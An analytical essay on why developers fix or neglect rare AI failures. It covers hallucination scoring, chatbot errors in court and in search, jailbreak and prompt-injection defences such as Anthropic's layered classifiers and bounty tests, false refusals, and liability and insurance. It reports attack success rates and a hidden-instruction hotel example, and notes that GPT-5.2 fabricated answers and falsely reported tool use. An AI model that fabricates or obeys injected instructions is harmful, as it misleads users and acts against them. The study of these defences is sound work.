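With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and with 0.9 it loses nine. (For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

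Results from two small OpenAI models show how much the scoring can matter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Applying the penalties to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

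| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores two points higher under the usual scoring. The newer one scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. At the higher thresholds, both would have scored better by declining every question, although they might have guessed less if told about the penalty.

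The pretraining half of the explanation is more secure than the half about tests. The pretraining result is a theorem, though it concerns a model that nobody sells to the public and facts that follow no pattern. The claim about tests depends partly on how companies behave, and the paper contains no experiment in which changing the scoring of popular benchmarks led to models that hallucinate less. Developers choose their own training rewards, and OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it looked slightly worse on accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but adds other causes, such as training on human ratings that reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. That account also fits GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning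 and less closely afterwards.

Web search reduces errors about facts missing from a model's training text, because the model can look up a detail such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

The proposed penalty also depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy, at least roughly. If the model is 99% confident in a false statement, a confidence threshold of 0.9 won't stop it from answering. To reduce errors to one in a million this way, a developer would need a threshold of something like 0.999999, where a wrong answer loses 999,999 points, and a model whose confidence is accurate at that level. That model would decline to answer almost every question, and few people would pay for it, so commercial pressure works against such a high threshold.

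### Customers, courts and search results

Chatbots' false statements caused embarrassment early on. By 2023, lawyers had paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited cases a chatbot had invented. The best-known ruling on a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow such claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

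Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The sum was small, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. Still, a business that puts a chatbot on its website now has an obvious reason to ask its supplier about accuracy.

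Google's AI Overviews brought the same problem to a much larger audience. Oumi, an AI company, ran 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA for the New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to its newer Gemini 3 model. Google said the study had "serious holes".

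The number of wrong answers depends on how many searches produce an Overview. If all of Google's five trillion searches a year did, the remaining 9% would amount to 450 billion wrong answers a year, or 1.2 billion a day and 51 million an hour, and the Times accordingly wrote of tens of millions an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives half that annual total, 225 billion, which suggests Chandler assumed that about half of searches produce an Overview. If Google shows only 83 million Overviews a day, the low estimate from its user numbers, about 7.5 million a day are wrong.

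The larger weakness is the 9% error rate. It comes from SimpleQA questions, which are unlike everyday searches such as a pharmacy's opening hours, and nobody has published an error rate for a random sample of real Overviews. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) also calls the hourly totals difficult to pin down. They are useful only as a rough ceiling. But even if the true error rate were a hundred times lower and Google showed as few Overviews as its user numbers allow, it would still give about 75,000 wrong answers a day.

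Oumi's study also found that the share of correct answers that the linked sources failed to confirm rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second, according to The Decoder. A person who checks an Overview by following its links is therefore less likely to be able to tell whether the answer is right.

OpenAI now features accuracy prominently in its model documents and launch announcements, which suggests that it thinks customers care about it. The GPT-5 card says that training focused partly on reducing factual errors, both with and without web search. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 and explained what this meant for professionals who use the model for research, analysis and decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than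 GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to a second-hand summary, Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026).

OpenAI's figures should be read with some caution, since the company chooses the prompts, the grader and the model to compare against. The launch post for GPT-5.2 claimed a 30% improvement, while the system card described GPT-5.2 Thinking that same day as performing "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. These claims can both be true, because the size of the improvement depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. The news site AIgazine gives values from the card's chart, and if it read them correctly, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's rate was therefore about 21% lower than GPT-5's, and the rest of the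 announced gain reversed the increase in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

Figures from different system cards don't form a reliable trend. In August, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of responses. In December, it reported 1.1% and 7.3% for what appears to be the same model. The first rate fell by three quarters and the second rose by half, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading.

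### Errors that customers don't notice

This is good evidence that developers respond to common, visible errors. The evidence that they also care about rare ones is more mixed, partly because fixing rare errors barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose a model makes factual errors in 50,000 of every million replies, and 50 of those errors are dangerous, such as a wrong dose or a wrong court deadline. Removing all 50 would lower the error rate from 5% to 4.995%, while removing 1,000 wrong birthdays would lower it to 4.9%. A team that reports only the overall rate would show twenty times as much improvement by fixing the birthdays. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose has the same limitation, as they acknowledge, because it treats all errors as equally bad.

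General remedies can still prevent rare errors. Each little-known fact comes up in very few conversations, but together such facts cause a large share of hallucinations. When OpenAI trains a model to search the web or to admit that it doesn't know, it prevents false answers to many questions its testers never thought of, including some medical and legal ones. This is probably the main way that work on common errors reduces rare ones. It helps least with errors that are stated with high confidence and supported by an apparently reliable source.

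OpenAI also tests some fields separately because mistakes there are serious. In law and tax, for example, hallucination rates are below 1%, but that still allows many errors. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, about one in 13 answers with eight claims will contain a false one.

OpenAI tests its models' medical answers with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against written criteria, and HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around clinicians' work. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score on HealthBench Professional rose from 46.2 to 64.7. The score on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed were important, barely changed, from 95.6 to 95.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which flaws in the test hide any further progress. The last few points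 missing from a perfect score could therefore be due to grading mistakes or bad medical answers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has reported in its system cards how each new model does on conversations that users flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. Flagged conversations are a sensible source of hard cases, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. But users can flag only the errors they recognise. Someone who believes a false statement about a medicine has no reason to report it, so the collection probably contains too few of the most harmful mistakes.

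GPT-5.2 shows that a model can improve on average while getting much worse in an unusual situation. OpenAI monitors its models for deception, which includes invented facts and citations and false reports about tool use. In a sample of real traffic, the deception rate fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI also asked both models questions about missing charts and told them to answer in a strict format, such as a single integer. GPT-5.1 made up an answer 34.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. OpenAI explained that the new model gave more weight to following the format than to declining. The company tested for this failure and published the result, which suggests it did not simply neglect the problem, but it released the model anyway. A user who asks for one number from a scan or an invoice but forgets to attach the file could get a made-up answer in much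 the same way.

OpenAI came closest to stating its attitude to rare fabrications when it released GPT-5.6 in 2026. Before the release, it replayed ChatGPT conversations and counted, among other things, fabricated facts. This category is much narrower than factual error because OpenAI identifies fabrications from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI forecast some increases from the replay, apparently including one in fabricated facts, but did not consider them particularly high-risk because the overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and the grader for that category was imprecise. At three billion messages a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would still mean 30,000 fabrications a day, and the harm would depend on what they were about.

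## Why did resistance to jailbreaks become a product priority?

People search for jailbreaks deliberately, and once they find one, they can repeat it and tell others. A developer therefore can't estimate how common jailbreaks are from ordinary conversations, as it can for fabricated facts, which turn up by chance.

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only in response to a very odd wording, which one ordinary message in a trillion happens to contain. At three billion messages a day, the formula $Np$ predicts one such failure every 333 days. Then somebody discovers the wording and posts it on a forum, and 1,000 people send it 20 times a day each. If it works half the time, the model now fails 10,000 times a day. With $M$ for the number of messages that use the technique and $s$ for its success rate, the expected number of failures is

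$$E[\text{failures}] = Np + Ms.$$

Before someone discovers the jailbreak, $M$ is zero, and the developer can't tell from sampling ordinary traffic how large it could become. Making a jailbreak expensive to find offers only limited protection, because one person can find it and share it with everyone else. If finding it took $10,000 worth of work and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $10 per person.

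In a draft scale from summer 2026, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The score does not depend on how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar four-part scale later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

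On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

### When the user is the victim

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker and gets what they wanted. Any victim is usually someone else, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Most of the harm therefore falls on society, and the developer may bear none of it.

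Prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, meant to make it act against its user. For example, a customer asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the web pages contains an instruction to send the customer's personal details to a stranger. The victim is a paying user who did nothing unusual, so a company considering giving an agent access to its email has an obvious reason to ask about prompt injection before it buys.

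Agents that operate a web browser are especially exposed, as Anthropic explains, because they can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The number of users also works in the attacker's favour. If 100,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction and 0.5% of them obey it, the attacker has hijacked 500 agents by writing one sentence. (Agents sometimes exceed their instructions without any attacker, which is a separate problem.)

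### Filters that learn from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented defences against jailbreaks, a pair of filters from Anthropic. The filters target universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues reason that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. The real protection is weaker, since the novice can try again and a partial answer is sometimes enough.

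Anthropic trains the filters in four stages:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without the usual refusals writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and add jailbreak attempts, both known and newly invented.
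4. The researchers train two language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. They add a large stock of ordinary text from contractors so that the filters learn to leave normal requests alone.

One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After every token, the second filter estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples, without waiting for real users to ask about it.

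Anthropic then paid people to attack the filters. It chose 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom took an active part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top bounty was $15,000, and payouts totaled $95,000. An automated grader compared each answer with those of an unrestricted model and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much detail. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report met that standard for all ten questions, and none answered more than five in full detail.

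This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so it was too strict to sell. Anthropic then made a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with looser thresholds, a smaller underlying model and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

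The practical version faced only automated attacks in the paper, so the prototype's record against human attackers does not carry over to it. In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions, and that one team passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. One such discovery in 300,000 interactions would be an excellent failure rate if users ran into it by accident, but attackers need to find only one universal jailbreak.

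### A cheaper filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In the old design, the filter that checked the reply had no access to the request, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. An "exchange classifier" that reads both fixed this but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters.

To cut the cost, the researchers let a cheap filter read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap filter costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

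$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first design of this kind, the first filter used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average was therefore $0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433$ of the compute needed to run the second filter every time. In the final design, a linear probe replaces the first filter. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations the main model already produces, so it adds almost no compute. It passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the compute for the whole system at about 1% of that needed to run its Claude Opus 4 model.

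When the probe passes an exchange on to the second, more compute-intensive filter, the decision is based on a weighted combination of the probe's score (55%) and the second filter's (45%). This works better than combining two ordinary filters because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the second filter's.

Checking a reply at every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one suspicious word is not enough to trigger an alarm.

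They compared four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers with at least half the usual detail to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (old filters = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
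| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving is clear, but the evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. If it were no harder to break than the old filters, which let through 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. They would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties and questions also changed between rounds.

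No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the two-stage or final version. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a paid test finds a jailbreak depends on who takes part and how long they are willing to try.

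### Millions of false refusals

A false refusal happens when a model or its filter blocks a harmless request. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of messages would block 2.5 million a day. The numbers below apply Anthropic's published rates to a service of that size.

| Anthropic's filters | Share refused | Refusals a day at 2.5 billion messages |
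|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 1.1 billion |
| 2025 improved method, same weapons rules | 1.74% | 43.5 million |
| 2025 practical version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 9.5 million |
| 2026 final version | 0.05% | 1.25 million |

Almost all of these refusals would be mistakes. If one message in a million were a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, a filter that blocked 0.05% of messages would stop about 500 harmless ones for each attempt it caught.

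Anthropic advertises the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 0.38% is based on about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 0.2% to 0.55%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own build of the old filters, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final version's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate versions refused even less.

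An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. A chemistry teacher may run into the filter every week, while most users never see it. Unlike someone who believes a false statement, a user whose harmless request is refused notices the error immediately and can complain or switch to a competitor.

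Commercial pressure pushes developers towards looser filters as well as stronger ones. Anthropic faced both pressures within weeks of releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It also gave the filters a larger "safety margin" than ever before, deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless.

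Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The models returned after 19 days, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

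Anthropic says that many weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, and the jailbreak would have scored very low on the company's own scale. Anthropic's product was at stake in that judgement, but if it is right, a minor failure took a flagship product off the market for almost three weeks. The earlier calculation of how far a company would lower its failure rate used an average cost per failure, which is a poor guide when a single failure can have that effect.

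To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a wrongly flagged request usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Anthropic then began to loosen the safeguards. Its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced that an update had cut the number of biology questions handed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The product page *Made with Fable 5.1* advertises 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

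Customers were still complaining in November. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software developer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for security problems in the developer's own product. The agent found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. According to the post, applying for an exemption means waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any special protection from data retention. The developer points out that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. One post doesn't show how many customers feel this way, but Anthropic had predicted that the filters would frustrate users.

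Customers also object to safeguards they cannot see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### How hard are the safeguards to break?

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on prompt injection in its system cards and elsewhere. The table gives results for three of its models. The results come from Anthropic's post about its browser extension and from two VentureBeat articles on system cards from 2026, one about Opus 4.6 and the other titled *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026).

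| Model | Test | Successful attacks without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser, share of attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that the models became easier to hijack. On the test in the last row, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% without safeguards. The type of work matters at least as much as the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards.

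The next system card, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the earlier rule of thumb of $3/n$. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Progress is fast, but OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

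Comparing developers is harder. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covers prompt injection in a single section, which reports tests of known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and other services. An attacker who adapts to the defence will usually succeed more often than a fixed list of old attacks.

A low success rate on one attempt can also give a false sense of security. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap at 100 probably means that failures cluster here too, with some targets resisting nearly every attack and others failing quickly, so a persistent attacker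 can look for the weak ones.

The best independent evidence on jailbreaks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But the time its experts needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, as Computer Weekly reported. For biological misuse, the time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse.

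If finding a jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, that will discourage someone acting on impulse, but it is a small obstacle for a determined group or for anyone who can copy the jailbreak from a forum. The extra time helps most if the developer learns of a jailbreak and blocks it before many people use it.

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared developers' resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's researchers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

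Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field the researchers tested cost $58, and doing so for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker who learns from each attempt can do considerably better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a jailbreak has also gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

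### Safety policy, law and sales

Developers put effort into jailbreak resistance. Their reasons matter to the claim of neglect, because effort that depends on a company's safety policy could stop if the policy changed, even if the company's customers stayed the same.

The documents tie the weapons filters to safety policy first. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did the work as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to guard against misuse as its models become more capable. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which asks for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, likewise refers to a safety level called ASL-3. Other large developers have comparable policies. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says every member company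 has published one covering advanced cyber threats. These policies set capability thresholds and require additional safeguards for a model that crosses one if it could otherwise enable serious harm.

The policies also give the filters a commercial purpose, even if no customer ever asks for them. A developer that follows its policy cannot sell a powerful model until the safeguards are good enough, so the filters indirectly protect its revenue. Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards to "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities". In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic describes the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". After June 2026, Anthropic also knew that the government could stop sales over a single jailbreak.

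Resistance to prompt injection is directly linked to sales because it protects the customer. Anthropic published its browser results alongside a new release of its Chrome extension, compared them with the original version's, and warned that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk". A customer who gives an agent access to a company inbox is paying for protection from other people. A filter against chemical weapons, by contrast, benefits someone who wants homework help only by making the world slightly safer.

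Customers who have pressed directly for changes to weapons and cyber filters have mostly wanted fewer false refusals, and Anthropic has responded. Nothing in the company's own accounts suggests that ordinary buyers asked for stricter filters. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this. Google and xAI compete for many of the same customers as Anthropic and OpenAI, but their models were far easier to break. Time may explain some of the gap, since the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. But FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and other companies had already deployed defences against these attacks. If buyers had insisted on protection against misuse, Google and xAI would have had a strong reason to copy those defences sooner.

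## Which rare failures does commercial pressure leave unfixed?

Developers have a stronger commercial incentive to fix a coding agent that deletes a paying customer's files than to prevent jailbreaks, which usually harm third parties. File deletion happens often enough for somebody to notice, the customer can recognise it and trace it to the product, and the developer bears much of the cost through refunds and lost business. If any one of these conditions is missing, a failure can go unfixed for years in a successful product.

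### A failure that nobody has seen

Take an invented service that answers 2.5 billion queries a day and has a failure rate of one in $10^{14}$ per query. It answers about $9.1 \times 10^{11}$ queries a year, so the failure happens about once in 110 years. Suppose that the failure is an answer that helps somebody start a pandemic, and that the damage comes to $10 trillion. (For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate of $16 trillion for what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.) The expected loss to society is then

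$$\frac{\$10\ \text{trillion}}{110\ \text{years}} \approx \$91\ \text{billion a year}.$$

An engineer who spends ten years at the company has a 91% chance of leaving before the failure happens. The company also can't infer much from its clean record. By the $3/n$ rule, three years without a catastrophe show only that catastrophes probably happen less than once a year. If the service grew tenfold, the average wait would fall to 11 years, but the company would still discover the failure only when it caused a disaster.

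Now suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. Even if it loses everything, it can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is about $9.1 billion a year. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that, when choosing precautions, someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because the loss is $30,000 either way.

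The simplest version of the model is in Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Let $x$ be the amount spent on care, $P(x)$ the probability of an accident, $h$ the harm and $y$ the assets of the party that causes it. Society would like to minimise $x + P(x)h$, but a party that cares only about its own expected costs minimises

$$x + P(x)\min(y, h).$$

When $y$ is less than $h$, that party stops spending when $-P'(x)\,y = 1$, which means one more dollar of care would save it exactly one dollar. In the example, $h$ is ten times $y$, so the company stops when the next dollar would still prevent $10 of harm.

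Shavell's model also predicts that judgment-proof parties take on too many dangerous activities. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the invented chatbot were worth $50 billion a year to everybody who gains from it, society would be better off without it, but the company would still run it as long as its own share of the gains exceeded its costs, including the $9.1 billion.

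An expected loss of $9.1 billion a year is still a strong incentive. A company that believed the figure would spend billions on prevention, and its limited assets would explain only why it didn't spend more. The bigger problem is that nobody knows the failure rate.

| Failure rate per query | Average wait | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $10^{13}$ | 11 years | $913 billion a year | $91 billion a year |
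| 1 in $10^{14}$ | 110 years | $91 billion a year | $9.1 billion a year |
| 1 in $10^{16}$ | 11,000 years | $913 million a year | $91 million a year |
| 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1.1 million years | $9.1 million a year | $0.9 million a year |

Three years without a failure are consistent with every row of the table, and extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries would mean going at least ten orders of magnitude beyond the data. An optimistic manager can therefore assume the bottom row is correct without contradicting any evidence, and competitors who assume this will ship sooner.

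### Making the developer pay

Changing the liability rules can help a little even if the company's assets stay the same. Suppose that a precaution costs $5 billion a year and halves the risk in the example. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The precaution would save this company only about $4.6 billion, so the company wouldn't buy it, even though it would save society $46 billion. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. If the courts accept the precaution as sufficient care, the company will spend the $5 billion to avoid its entire expected liability of $9.1 billion.

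Shavell's 1986 paper proves that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does when a party can't pay for all the harm it might cause. But a court can apply the negligence rule only if it knows what a careful developer would have done, which is hard to establish for an unprecedented failure. A company that met the standard would also pay nothing if harm still occurred.

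An essay in Noema argues that the law should instead impose strict liability for advanced AI, as it does for keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. It concedes that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) adds that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

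Courts could get around the limit on a developer's assets by charging more for smaller accidents that the developer can afford. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages when a harm is correlated with an uninsurable risk. In the example, each catastrophe leaves $9 trillion unpaid. If there were 1,000 lesser accidents of the same kind for every catastrophe, or about nine a year, adding $9 billion to the damages for each accident would cover the gap. However, the court would have to guess the ratio, and the method would not work for a failure that produces no lesser accidents.

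Friedman would make the other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Companies would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. But a company could also take more risks if its rivals will pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also acknowledges that the scheme does little if courts rarely find developers liable. Covering the loss in the example would take the entire value of ten companies worth $1 trillion each.

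Compulsory insurance addresses the same problem before an accident happens. In Shavell's 2005 example, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $500 to the person instead of $100, as long as the insurer can observe it and lowers the premium to match.

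Compulsory insurance makes things worse if the insurer can't observe the insured party's precautions, since that party then has less to lose. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device but may struggle to check how well its operators are trained. AI involves both kinds of precaution. An insurer could verify that a weapons filter is switched on, but neither the insurer nor the developer can verify that training has left a model with a failure rate of one in $10^{18}$ rather than one in $10^{14}$.

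Even an imperfect insurer may judge risk better than an auditor the developer picked, because the insurer loses its own capital if it underestimates the risk. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers mandatory insurance for this reason. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points to nuclear power as a precedent for combining limited strict liability with mandatory insurance, but calls the combination "not a substitute for regulation".

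Private insurers also lack the money for the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the federal government prepare to cover correlated losses that the market cannot absorb, much as it does for nuclear accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and spend the fees it collects on safety research.

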